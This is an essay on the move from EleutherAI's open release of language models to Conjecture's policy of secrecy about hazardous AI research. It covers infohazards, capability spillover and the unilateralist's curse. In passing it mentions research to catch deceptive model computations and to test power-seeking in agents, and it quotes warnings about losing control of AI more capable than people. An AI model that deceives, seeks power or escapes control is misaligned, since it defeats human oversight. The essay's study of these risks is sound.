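# Conjecture's shift from open models to secrecy about hazardous research

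## The case for releasing models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the fast.ai site, argued for release, mainly because that side had received little careful thought. It did not claim to know whether OpenAI had chosen wrongly. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, in The Gradient, argued against release. It observed that nearly everyone in the field treats access to AI as good in itself, but argued that what people do with AI matters more as AI grows stronger. It added that the familiar comparison with Photoshop, which also made forgery easy, did not settle the question.

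Connor Leahy had access to many of Google's AI chips through his own GPT-2 project. He later co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and gave away large language models, and in 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. In 2020 OpenAI described the much larger GPT-3 but did not release it. EleutherAI recalled a year later that Leahy's access to the chips let a few enthusiasts on a chat server attempt a copy. They planned to publish the copy's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone could download, run and alter the model.

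Leahy defended the plan in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*. He argued that convincing digital content would become cheap whether or not EleutherAI released anything, but that the volunteers could affect who got to examine the models. Academics on small budgets would look for faults such as learned prejudice if they had a model to work on, and without that scrutiny the faults would turn up in products.

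### The argument of 2021

The volunteers explained their position more fully in EleutherAI's 2021 *Why Release a Large Language Model*. They called release a trade-off but said they were by then "quite certain" that it benefited society overall. Some of their reasons are stronger than others.

The case for release rested mainly on the premise that others could already build such models. EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper on it, because the paper showed how simple the model was in principle. Developers could enlarge a known design, and the evidence so far suggested that it would keep improving as it grew. Once the paper was out, nobody could do much to stop a well-funded organisation from building such a model. OpenAI had estimated its lead over imitators at about six months at best, and EleutherAI could name half a dozen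 comparable projects in the United States, China and South Korea.

EleutherAI then reasoned that if unpaid volunteers with donated computing power could build such a model, almost anyone could. This overreaches a little, because the donation was unusual. Black, Biderman and colleagues report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that 96 high-end processors ran for 1,830 hours to train the 20-billion-parameter model of that name, which EleutherAI released in February 2022. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the processors free, but a global chip shortage still delayed the project for months. CoreWeave had originally offered enough computing power for a model of GPT-3's size, but the group stopped at about a ninth of that size.

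*Publication decisions for large language models*, an outside analysis, roughly estimates how long secrecy about methods delays an imitator. Its author estimated that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code beforehand, GPT-NeoX-20B would have arrived two months sooner (90% interval: one to six months) and Meta's OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's full size, two weeks sooner (90% interval: one to six weeks). The author attributed the difference to Meta's larger and more experienced staff. These are one person's judgements, but they support EleutherAI's view that secrecy hardly slows rich companies. They give less support to the claim about "just about anyone", because EleutherAI's volunteers were delayed about four times as long as Meta, and a group with less skill or no donor would presumably be delayed longer. Publishing the weights removes the delay for all of them, since a user who downloads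 a model needs neither the training code nor the processors to train it.

EleutherAI answered that the damage from such technologies was probably heavy-tailed, with the most dangerous 1% of actors responsible for more than 99% of it. If those actors are also well-funded, they will get their models anyway, and withholding weights only deprives everybody else. EleutherAI's post offers no data for this. If the harm came instead from many people of modest means, such as spammers and harassers, keeping weights private would do more good than EleutherAI thought.

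EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first AI able to transform society would be a scaled-up transformer, the design behind GPT-3, with no radically new scientific idea in it. If so, safety researchers with access to its weaker relatives could study them while they were still harmless. GPT-3 already existed and no disaster had followed, so models of that scale could not be world-endingly dangerous, and researchers could use the time before stronger ones arrived. They needed large models because some abilities appear only at that scale. EleutherAI's example was the improvement large models show when the prompt includes a few worked examples of a task. Paid access to somebody else's model was not always enough, because interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a trained network, have to read and change the model's weights.

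EleutherAI also denied that withholding models protected anyone. It regarded machine-written propaganda as one more attack on public debate, alongside troll farms and recommendation algorithms that were already doing more harm, and it wanted people to study these attacks and develop countermeasures. It called language models a "Photoshop for text", a comparison that The Gradient's author had resisted, and noted that society had not banned Photoshop or restricted research on image manipulation. In its view, a company that put its model behind a commercial interface gave up little or nothing to appear safe.

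EleutherAI's case for releasing models reflected its distrust of companies as the only holders of knowledge about them. In July 2021 it wrote that for-profit firms have explicit incentives to play down risks and to discourage outsiders from probing their systems. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, later told the US Senate in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test the limits of their models, and that the filters on popular commercial models are much better at making a model look safe than at making it safe. EleutherAI still lists among its aims that the ability to study such models should not be limited to a handful of companies.

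The argument about countermeasures applies to harms that build up gradually enough for defenders to learn, but not to a model that could do irreparable damage on first use. EleutherAI acknowledged this and said it would not release a quadrillion-parameter model, about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, if it had one, because no one could know what it might be capable of.

### Coming second

Much of the case therefore holds only for models weaker than the best existing ones. The fact that GPT-3 caused no catastrophe is evidence about models of its size but a poor guide to much larger ones. EleutherAI borrowed the line "The only secret was that it was possible" from talk of the atomic bomb. That line applies only after somebody has shown that the thing is possible, so the first developer to build a more capable model still has a secret to keep. The argument that withholding a model is futile also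 assumes that rivals are level or ahead. But the arguments that safety researchers need access and that knowledge should not be left with a few companies apply to models of any strength, and they become more pressing near the frontier.

These considerations pull against each other, and Black and colleagues had to deal with both when they justified the release of GPT-NeoX-20B. They expected AI able to transform society to arrive, and expected catastrophe if its values did not match people's. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, lagged far behind research that makes them more powerful. They wanted outsiders to have models as close to the cutting edge as possible, and they had particular experiments in mind. Researchers might

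- trace the computations by which a model reaches an answer, in the hope of catching deceptive ones;
- use a language model's picture of human values to score the behaviour of other systems;
- make a model write out its reasoning in readable steps;
- have it simulate an agent pursuing a goal, and test whether such agents seek power less than agents trained for a reward;
- hand parts of alignment research over to the model.

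Work of the last kind, they noted, might speed up capabilities research too, meaning work that makes AI more powerful.

The GPT-NeoX-20B paper acknowledged that releasing the model might accelerate capabilities research and so leave less time to solve alignment. It argued that nobody could halt all such research, so it was sensible to favour projects that advance alignment more than capabilities. The paper held that GPT-NeoX-20B qualified because the laboratories pushing hardest already had much better models and would gain little from this one. It added that the most valuable finding about capabilities, that scaling up works, was common knowledge, and that plenty of groups had managed the engineering. The paper said its argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and asked all other developers to think carefully about what to release, how and when.

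EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B trailed the leading models. On ordinary language tasks it performed between Curie and DaVinci, two models that OpenAI sold access to, and other developers had already reached 530 billion parameters. Results in mathematics support the argument for release less well. Black and colleagues found that GPT-J, an earlier EleutherAI model with 6 billion parameters, matched the full GPT-3 on a set of mathematical problems despite being about a thirtieth of its size. They took this as a strong sign that the training data made the difference.

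EleutherAI had also published that data. The Pile is 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, much of it scientific papers and program code. To test it, its makers trained identical models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal samples of the Pile and of two collections of ordinary web text. *The Pile* (2021) reports the results as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. The model trained on the Pile scored 5.59 on a standard test of encyclopedia articles, against 8.27 and 11.75 for the other two models. It did about as well as the better of those two on a second test, which involved completing passages of prose. The makers also predicted that a model of GPT-3's size trained on the Pile would do significantly better than GPT-3 at research and software tasks.

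That is a finding about how to build stronger models, and EleutherAI shared it with everyone, including the leading laboratories. Black and colleagues could reply that any competent group can assemble a dataset. The outside analysis partly supports them, estimating that the lack of large datasets and of code to process them delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by only four weeks. Still, the claim that the leading laboratories had little to learn from EleutherAI is better supported for the weights than for the training recipe.

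EleutherAI attached few conditions to the weights. In *Announcing 20B* (2022), the group called the model a research artifact and advised against putting it into products without careful consideration, but it chose a permissive licence that lets users decide. It released the weights for download a week after the announcement, a delay meant to thank the donors of computing power. Black and colleagues also offered snapshots of the model taken every 1,000 training steps, for research on how abilities develop. About a year later, EleutherAI reported that it had received no serious requests for them.

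By then the need for access had changed too. In February 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest language model that anyone could freely download. By the end of that year it was tied for sixth, and the largest open model matched the original GPT-3. EleutherAI concluded that the world no longer relied on it to train big models, and turned to studying them.

### Research in public channels

EleutherAI not only released its results but also did its research in public, a practice its members defended on separate grounds. *EleutherAI: Going Beyond "Open Science" to "Science in the Open"* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory that consists of a server on the chat service Discord. Anyone may join, and people count as members if they say they are. Projects begin when somebody has a question, recruits volunteers and asks for a share of the group's computing power. Nearly all discussion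 is written, in channels that any visitor can read and search. Only a few channels, used for administration and moderation, are private.

Other open projects did more of their work in private. BigScience worked in an invitation-only chat group, and LAION did a substantial part of its research on a second, private server before making it public.

Phang and colleagues claim mostly practical benefits. Strangers working on similar problems offer advice, and people share failed experiments and half-tested hunches that would never appear in a journal. Newcomers can read a project's history and start helping, and some with no research background were leading projects within weeks. The evidence is the group's own experience, and the paper presents it that way.

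EleutherAI's openness extended to training runs. While GPT-NeoX-20B was training, the group left a live record of the run on a public page, without announcing it, to see who would notice. As far as the group could tell, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan. Other users there ignored the post at first, then rediscovered the run more than a week later, and questions about the model followed.

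Phang and colleagues are frank about the drawbacks of EleutherAI's approach. Volunteers lose interest and leave work undone. Better-funded groups can pick up an idea from the channels and publish it first, sometimes without credit, a risk EleutherAI accepted. Under the heading "Not Everything Should Be Public", they discuss the drawback most relevant here, which is that some research can be used for harm as well as good. The group thought seriously about its major releases, but it could not examine every conversation on an open server in the same way, so it relied on community norms for those. Such norms depend on each member recognising a hazardous idea before posting it, because anyone on the server can read it afterwards.

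### What EleutherAI kept to itself

EleutherAI never had a rule of publishing everything, as Leahy has said many times. He said the group thought certain models should be open for certain reasons, and that it would not have released one that surpassed the state of the art or was unprecedented in size. "Unprecedented" here must mean larger than any known model, including private ones, because each of EleutherAI's main releases was the largest public model of its kind when it came out.

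EleutherAI also kept some findings quiet. According to Leahy, members discovered at least two ways of making models more capable before anyone else did, and kept them secret. The one he named is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. EleutherAI later published the idea. This account relies on Leahy's word, though he thought he had shown an early draft to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who could confirm it. Black and colleagues also list readable intermediate steps among promising safety methods. The technique makes a model both better at solving problems and easier to inspect, so it could not be classed as only safety or only capabilities research.

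Leahy reported difficulties keeping such things quiet on a server where nearly every channel was public. He thought the members had shown remarkable restraint for such an open group, but that a community of that kind could contain information only up to a point. These difficulties were part of why he wanted a formal policy at Conjecture. He also expressed less confidence in the releases than the 2021 post had. He acknowledged that releasing GPT-J may have been a mistake, but he did not believe it was, partly because interpretability researchers had made good use of the model.

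### Conjecture set against these arguments

Conjecture introduced itself in April 2022, two months after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, with a publication policy of "non-disclosure-by-default" and internal review of everything it shared (Conjecture, 2022). Two of its three founders, Leahy and Sid Black, had co-written the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, Black as a lead author. Leahy denied that starting the company reflected any deep shift in his beliefs about open release.

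His denial is only half convincing for finished models. EleutherAI had always decided case by case, and Conjecture left itself room to release a model if outside alignment researchers approved. But Conjecture's default was not to release models, even though it proposed to train state-of-the-art ones without pushing the frontier forward. Black and colleagues had wanted outsiders to have very similar models, and by their reasoning the leading laboratories would have learned little from them.

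Conjecture's secrecy about ideas is more consistent with EleutherAI's case for releasing models than it looks. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers one kind of information hazard, true information that could hasten the arrival of artificial general intelligence if it spread. EleutherAI had argued that the damage from GPT-3 came from the knowledge that scaling works. Because that knowledge was already public, releasing a copy of the model was harmless on this view. The same reasoning gives a laboratory that discovers a far cheaper way to train networks good reason to keep quiet, since announcing the method would spread dangerous knowledge that nobody has yet published.

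The policy goes further than that premise justifies. Conjecture presumes it is hazardous even to reveal that the company uses, or is interested in using, a published technique for training networks faster. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper is full of such disclosures. For instance, Black and colleagues explain that they compute two parts of each layer in parallel, which had raised training speed by 15% in an earlier EleutherAI codebase. Less than six months later, Conjecture, Black's own company, would have treated that sentence as internal information, because it held that such remarks draw attention to powerful ideas. That view is hard to reconcile with the belief that other groups can easily supply the engineering and that withholding is futile.

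Conjecture differed most clearly from EleutherAI in how it handled work that nobody had yet assessed. At EleutherAI, people posted half-formed ideas in a public channel unless they thought better of it. At Conjecture, any new project that could conceivably lead to more capable AI was to start out secret, and the policy lists EleutherAI's public channels among the places where staff could post only public information. Leahy argued that a laboratory can always publish later but can never take a publication back. Starting in secret gives up most of what Phang and colleagues valued, since passing strangers can correct only the unfinished work they can see. Conjecture was aware of this loss, and its policy describes 99% of ideas as "brain food", whose entire worth lies in sharing them.

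Conjecture had the least to offer on the concentration of knowledge in a few companies. It said it trained its own large models partly because some properties might appear only close to the state of the art, where most models are private. This is EleutherAI's argument for access, but Conjecture had met the need only for its own staff. An independent researcher who wanted to study those models would be in the same position as EleutherAI's volunteers had been with GPT-3. Conjecture was also a for-profit company that planned to sell products, nine months after EleutherAI had warned about the incentives of such companies. The founders kept complete control, which protected the mission from investors but meant that everyone else had to trust the founders. Leahy conceded that he knew of no reliable way to bind himself to the public interest, and pointed to his past conduct instead.

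## The case for secrecy by default

Conjecture asked for that trust because its founders believed that an open laboratory could do irreversible damage. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to arrive soon. They also feared that alignment research would teach other developers to build stronger systems. If they were right on both counts, a laboratory set up to reduce the danger might bring it closer by publishing a paper it could not take back.

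A small acceleration matters more the sooner AGI is expected. Suppose a published finding brings AGI forward by six months. If AGI was thirty years away, safety researchers lose less than 2% of their remaining time, but if it was five years away, they lose 10%. The loss is probably worse than these percentages suggest, because the lost months come at the end, when the most people would be working on the problem and could study the models most like the dangerous ones.

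Short timelines also count against secrecy. If AGI is five years away, an alignment result withheld for two years loses much of its value to everyone outside Conjecture. The expectation of early AGI therefore supports Conjecture's rule only if the withheld material would do more for capabilities than for safety, or if reviewers release the useful part in time.

Some invented numbers show how irreversibility favours waiting. Suppose a laboratory thinks a result is 90% likely to be harmless. Publishing today would bring safety researchers a benefit of 10 if the result is harmless and cause a harm of 50 if it is not, for an average value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Suppose also that waiting six months would halve the benefit but reveal whether the result is harmless. The laboratory would then publish only in the harmless case, for an average of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Waiting is slightly better here,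 and its advantage grows with the possible harm. But it is better only because the laboratory learns something in the meantime. A laboratory that withholds the result and never reconsiders it gets nothing, and would have done better to publish.

One reason to make secrecy the default, rather than simply asking researchers to be careful, is that the rest of the field pushes them towards openness. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) describes strong norms of openness. Researchers protested against a new machine-learning journal because readers would have to pay for it, and leading conferences were starting to demand code and data. In that setting, a researcher who hesitates to publish has to justify silence to colleagues, whereas secrecy by default requires whoever wants to publish to justify doing so.

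A year earlier, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had raised the question of whether researchers should withhold or delay some findings for security reasons. It reported that researchers who withheld results then usually did so over intellectual property, for instance to stop a rival from publishing a follow-up first. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recommends disclosure norms that can scale to more powerful AI and are not too closely fitted to present technology. That is a reason to form the habit early, since a laboratory that works out its rules only after its first dangerous discovery has probably already told people about it.

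### Hazards of true information

Conjecture took its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition includes harm that nobody intends, which matters because the readers Conjecture worried about were mostly well-meaning engineers at other AI companies.

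Several of Bostrom's categories fit machine learning:

- A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Training code and model weights are the nearest equivalents.
- An idea hazard lies in a general thought that a capable group can work out for itself. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. The GPT-3 paper was one too, on EleutherAI's account of it.
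- An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public. A person looking for a way to do harm faces a huge number of possibilities, and a knowledgeable party who shows concern or interest shortens the search.

The last category gives a rationale for the strangest part of Conjecture's policy, the presumption that staff should not reveal an interest in published techniques. There are far more published tricks for training networks faster than researchers could ever test. If a team that has trained a 20-billion-parameter model reveals that it uses one of them, competitors learn which to try first. Such a remark from a leading laboratory would redirect a good deal of effort. Coming from Conjecture, a new company in London, it would presumably redirect much less, although engineers respected its founders' record.

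Bostrom's paper catalogued the ways information can do harm. He explicitly declined to estimate how common or serious the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of information, and he thought anyone drawing conclusions about policy would have to take up those questions first. His paper therefore does not show that secrecy is the right response. A laboratory can use his categories to notice a hazard it would have missed, but it still has to judge the size of the hazard.

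*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is about people who would use AI to attack others, and it suggests that trusted organisations might share some security research among themselves. That works if the danger comes from criminals, but not for the harm Conjecture feared, which was that the most capable laboratories would build something they could not control. A cautious researcher with that fear would most want to keep hazardous research from those laboratories, however honest they were.

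### Safety research that strengthens AI

Conjecture planned to do alignment research, so its secrecy makes sense only if such research can have dangerous by-products. The general point is uncontroversial. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of leading companies' safety publications, notes that work on safe development sometimes makes systems both safer and more capable. Others can then use the safety research to build stronger AI, which is called capability spillover. Chain-of-thought prompting, which EleutherAI's members kept quiet about for a while, is a clear example. Interpretability might also have this effect, since a researcher who understands what each part of a network does can also see which parts to improve or leave out.

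Market incentives make spillover worse. Companies have a commercial reason to adopt findings that make their models stronger, and a weaker reason to adopt findings that only make them safer. So even a paper that contributes equally to both could advance capabilities more than safety in practice. This is an inference from incentives, and it fails where customers pay for safety, as they do when they want a model that follows instructions reliably.

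*Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) rejects a natural reply to the case for secrecy, which is that the leading laboratories already know whatever a small safety group could tell them. On this view, safety-minded people gain from discussing capabilities, especially when they try to forecast how soon powerful AI will come. Capabilities researchers may read the discussion, the argument goes, but they have thought about the subject longer and more deeply, so they learn nothing new from it and it cannot speed anything up.

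Cameron D. objects that the conclusion does not follow for what the essay calls "high-surface-area" questions. These have many interlocking parts, connections to other fields, undiscovered better concepts, and several lines of thought that might help. Experts on such a question know more than outsiders overall but haven't tried every approach. The essay's example is prospect theory, a new line of thinking about how people choose under risk that transformed economics. If making AI more capable is a question of this kind, a person who knows less than the experts can still tell them something they don't know.

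This shows that outsiders can contribute, but not how often they do. Cameron D. acknowledges this and does not know what, if anything, should follow from the argument. The argument applies more strongly to Conjecture than to someone speculating on a forum, because Conjecture employed people who had trained large models and meant to train more. Its staff could test their ideas before describing them, which would make those ideas much more valuable to a competitor than guesses.

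### Why one optimist is enough

Even careful people who want the best for everyone will publish too much if each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose that five people can each publish a harmful result, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that somebody publishes is about 41%. In general, if N people each have a probability p of making the mistake, somebody publishes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For twenty people with the same 10% chance of error, that is about 88%.

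In the full model, p depends on how harmful the result is. Each person's estimate of its value is the true value plus a random error, and people act when their estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues work through the case where the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single person acts about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people acts is about half. When a result is only slightly harmful, someone nearly always misjudges it.

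Nobody in this model is selfish or leans towards publication, but the group's highest estimate determines the outcome, even if the average is very good. The larger the group, the further above the truth the highest estimate tends to be. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

Bostrom and colleagues take some of their examples from nuclear physics. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine The Progressive then worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite, and that ending it was worthwhile even though publication would help countries that wanted the bomb.

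The case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is closer to Conjecture's. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell no one, and other physicists who had realised this may have done the same. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Although Rotblat meant well and had thought about the danger, fear of a rival persuaded him to speak.

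Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, for example by demanding stronger evidence. If a result is as likely to be good as bad and each person's estimate of its value is as noisy as in the example above, each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four. They can do this without consulting each other, which matters for hazardous research because asking others for their opinion of a finding already spreads it.

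Another way is to hand the decision to somebody else, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". In the paper's deliberately silly example, the tallest person able to act decides for everyone. Even that rule removes the bias towards action, because only one person's judgement can go wrong. Conjecture's internal review works on the same principle. An employee cannot publish a result just because they think it is safe, and in the example with five people this reduces the risk from 41% to the reviewer's own 10%.

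The rule gives less protection outside the company. If five laboratories each hold the same harmful result and one of them adopts complete secrecy, the chance that it gets out falls only from 41% to 34%. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) likewise warns that other institutes may make the same discovery at the same time and publish it, and that people who have agreed to keep quiet may disclose it anyway. It nevertheless recommends restricting the spread of dangerous knowledge, avoiding some research altogether, and preparing the public for what will come out anyway. On that view, secrecy mostly delays disclosure, and the delay matters more to people with Conjecture's expectations about AGI than to anyone else.

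Researchers in other fields have acted together. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks, and the moratorium held until a conference produced guidelines the next year. Conjecture could bind only its own staff, but it could set an example.

The unilateralist's curse gives Conjecture only limited support. The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, but colleagues who share a theory of AI risk will tend to make the same ones. If their errors coincide completely, five people are no more likely to publish a harmful result than one. Giving the decision to one person also doesn't correct that person's own biases, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, a majority vote does better because a single extreme judgement cannot sway it.

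The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a good initiative. If five reviewers must all consent to publication, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial result, the result stays secret 41% of the time. A laboratory that adds vetoes to avoid publishing harmful results will also withhold more beneficial ones.

Bostrom and colleagues also discuss whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most people with his clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. They answer that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a fairer vote might include the public as well as those with access. They also suggest that scientists once deferred too much to authority, so some recklessness did good, but that this may have changed now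 that science rewards originality. That fits Conjecture's argument, since AI researchers in 2022 were under far more pressure to publish than to keep quiet.

### The precedent of 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley founded by Yudkowsky, adopted secrecy by default four years before Conjecture did. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

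MIRI's researchers were then trying to make vague questions about minds and goals precise enough to reason about. Soares thought that clearer concepts might also help people build powerful AI, in ways that nobody could predict at the outset. Conjecture later expressed the same fear of spillover. He also argued that researchers who have to ask whether each new thought is safe to share begin to avoid the thoughts themselves. If they know their work is private by default, they can follow an idea first and consider afterwards whether to share it. Finally, he preferred his staff to spend their time on research rather than on explaining it to outsiders.

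Conjecture could claim more plausibly than MIRI that its findings were dangerous. MIRI's work was largely theoretical, and a better concept of a goal was several steps away from a better product. Conjecture worked directly on large language models, so a finding about how to train them could be useful to a competitor within weeks. The psychological argument fits Conjecture less well, because the company kept some projects secret from most of its employees, who therefore had to watch what they told each other.

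MIRI kept its supporters despite its secrecy. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, recommended about $2.1 million for it in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020. A secretive laboratory can evidently keep the confidence of funders who already know it, but outsiders still have only the laboratory's word to rely on.

### Ideas and weights

Most of this argument concerns ideas, and a person can accept it without objecting to the release of finished models. For example, OpenAI published the idea behind GPT-3 in 2020 but did not release the weights. EleutherAI released model weights while staying quiet, for a time, about chain-of-thought prompting.

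Publishing ideas and releasing weights help different people. A cheaper way to train networks is most useful to whoever owns the most processors, so publishing it mainly helps the leading laboratories. Weights are most useful to people who could not have trained the model themselves. Someone who mainly fears that a leading laboratory will lose control of its systems therefore has good reason to keep ideas secret, but may not mind the release of a model that the leaders have already surpassed. Someone more worried about fraud, or about small groups obtaining weapons, has good reason to keep weights private and may welcome the publication of alignment methods.

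Releasing a model's weights spreads some knowledge of how to build models. The weights reveal much about the model's design, and outsiders who experiment on them find new techniques, which the leading laboratories can also read about.

Fear of powerful AI does not always lead to secrecy about ideas. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence within years unless someone intervenes. Under the plan, the United States and China would regulate advanced AI jointly, and all AI researchers would have access to the same information, from training code to model designs. Governments that disliked what they saw could agree to ban it. The plan would therefore publish what Conjecture wanted to hide, but it assumes that somebody has the power to stop dangerous work once it is visible. Conjecture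 had no such power in 2022, but it could at least avoid giving its discoveries to others who might use them.

A laboratory can also keep its methods secret while letting outsiders check its claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure that separate openness about evidence from openness about capabilities, to protect hazardous information and trade secrets. It sets few requirements for exploratory work and applies its full requirements only to claims that will inform decisions about deploying or governing AI. By that standard, Conjecture could have kept most early ideas to itself, but it would have had to share the evidence for any safety claim it wanted others to act on.

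Leahy's public statements gradually shifted from who should be able to see a model to whether anyone should build it. He had defended both the GPT-3 copy and GPT-J on the grounds of access for researchers. In March 2023 he and other signatories of an open letter asked all laboratories to pause for at least six months "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. No publication policy, open or closed, would satisfy that demand. Around the time of the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Britain that November, he warned that if people build systems more capable than themselves and do not control them, "then the future belongs to them, not us".

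The letter is compatible with part of what EleutherAI believed in 2021. It did not cover the release of models weaker than GPT-4, and EleutherAI had likewise said it would not release a model far beyond the existing ones. But the letter is hard to reconcile with the argument that withholding a model is futile because rivals will build the same thing anyway. Anyone who asks every laboratory to stop must think that they could, and if rivals can hold back, a release may cause harm that would not otherwise have happened.

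Leahy distrusted companies throughout. In 2023 he criticised the major AI developers for trying to escape government oversight. EleutherAI had responded to this distrust by giving outsiders the model weights, but Leahy now wanted governments to control the companies.

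## How the policy worked and what Conjecture published

Conjecture's rules on hazardous research gave Leahy much of the control over such research. The company posted the rules on 29 July 2022, partly so that outsiders could shame it if it broke them. It also hoped other organisations would adopt similar rules, because organisations with matching rules could talk more freely with each other.

The rules applied to employees, interns and collaborators from that date on. Conjecture justified them with a calculation about leaks. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that thirty people all keep them is 0.99^30, or 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. Conjecture concluded that a secret known to the whole company would get out, so staff had to keep secrets from each other too.

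### What the default covered

The policy was narrower than the "non-disclosure-by-default" Conjecture had announced in April. It covered only information that could directly advance AGI capabilities, not findings that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture noted that it would have to extend the policy explicitly to hide anything else.

New projects were secret by default only if they could conceivably make AI more capable. Other projects had no fixed default. Leahy, as "appointed infohazard coordinator", and the project's leader decided how secret each one should be. They were to discuss what information it covered, in what form that information already existed, and who knew or should know about it.

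The policy's scope therefore depended on how strictly staff read the word "conceivably". Almost any insight into how a language model works could conceivably help someone build a better one, so a strict reading would have made most of Conjecture's research secret. But the guidance for staff included a more relaxed example. An employee could openly discuss an experiment they thought would help alignment if they saw only a very small chance that it would boost capabilities, though Conjecture gave no figure for "very small".

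Beren Millidge, who did research at Conjecture, later proposed nearly the opposite rule in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023). He would let people call an idea hazardous only with strong evidence that it

- advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at a leading machine-learning conference;
- works on real systems at scale;
- is not already known in the field;
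- has no bearing on safety.

Almost no new idea could immediately meet the conditions in Millidge's rule, because the second condition alone requires large experiments. Under the rule, new ideas can therefore be shared until there is evidence for keeping them secret.

### The three levels

| Level | Who may know | How someone new gets access | How it becomes more open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list, always including the coordinator | A member asks the project leader and gives the other members a chance to object; the coordinator settles any objection and can veto even a unanimous yes | All members and the coordinator agree to make it private |
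| Private | One or more groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another laboratory | A member checks that the person belongs to a listed group, discusses the hazards with them and notifies colleagues | All members agree, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | No permission needed | Already open |

Conjecture applied these levels to whole projects or code repositories where it could, because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. It accepted that this would also restrict some harmless material. Members of a secret project could agree on a written list of facts that were safe to share more widely, which then counted as private rather than public. Conjecture generally discouraged using the private level because its boundaries were vague.

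Staff were not to volunteer that they were keeping a secret. But if someone asked directly, they were to admit that they had a policy of hiding certain things and explain why.

Making a project secret was much easier than making it public. Anyone could ask for a project to start as a secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. To publish it later, all its members had to agree twice, and both Leahy and the outsiders had to approve. Conjecture had not yet recruited the outsiders when the policy appeared. It was approaching candidates and gave four alignment researchers as examples, including Yudkowsky.

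A commenter on Conjecture's post pointed out that requiring everyone's consent makes a secret harder to release as more people learn it, because each of them can block it, even though a more widely known secret is presumably less sensitive.

Nobody could release a secret alone under these rules, which guards against the optimist's error that Bostrom and colleagues described, but one person could do a good deal to keep things secret. Leahy saw every secret and private project, helped set its level of secrecy, and made the final decision on who joined it. If he was unavailable, the role passed to Gabriel Alfour, the third founder, then to Black and then to a colleague named Adam. Conjecture wanted whoever ran the company to know about all of its research. A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum where the policy appeared, worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss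 all of it with, and suggested that two people should know everything.

### One finding, from idea to publication

Suppose a researcher at Conjecture is working on a public project about what the parts of a small language model do. She notices that one group of components contributes almost nothing, which is an ordinary interpretability finding. She also suspects that a developer who left those components out could train the same model with a fifth less computing power, and the policy was meant for this kind of idea.

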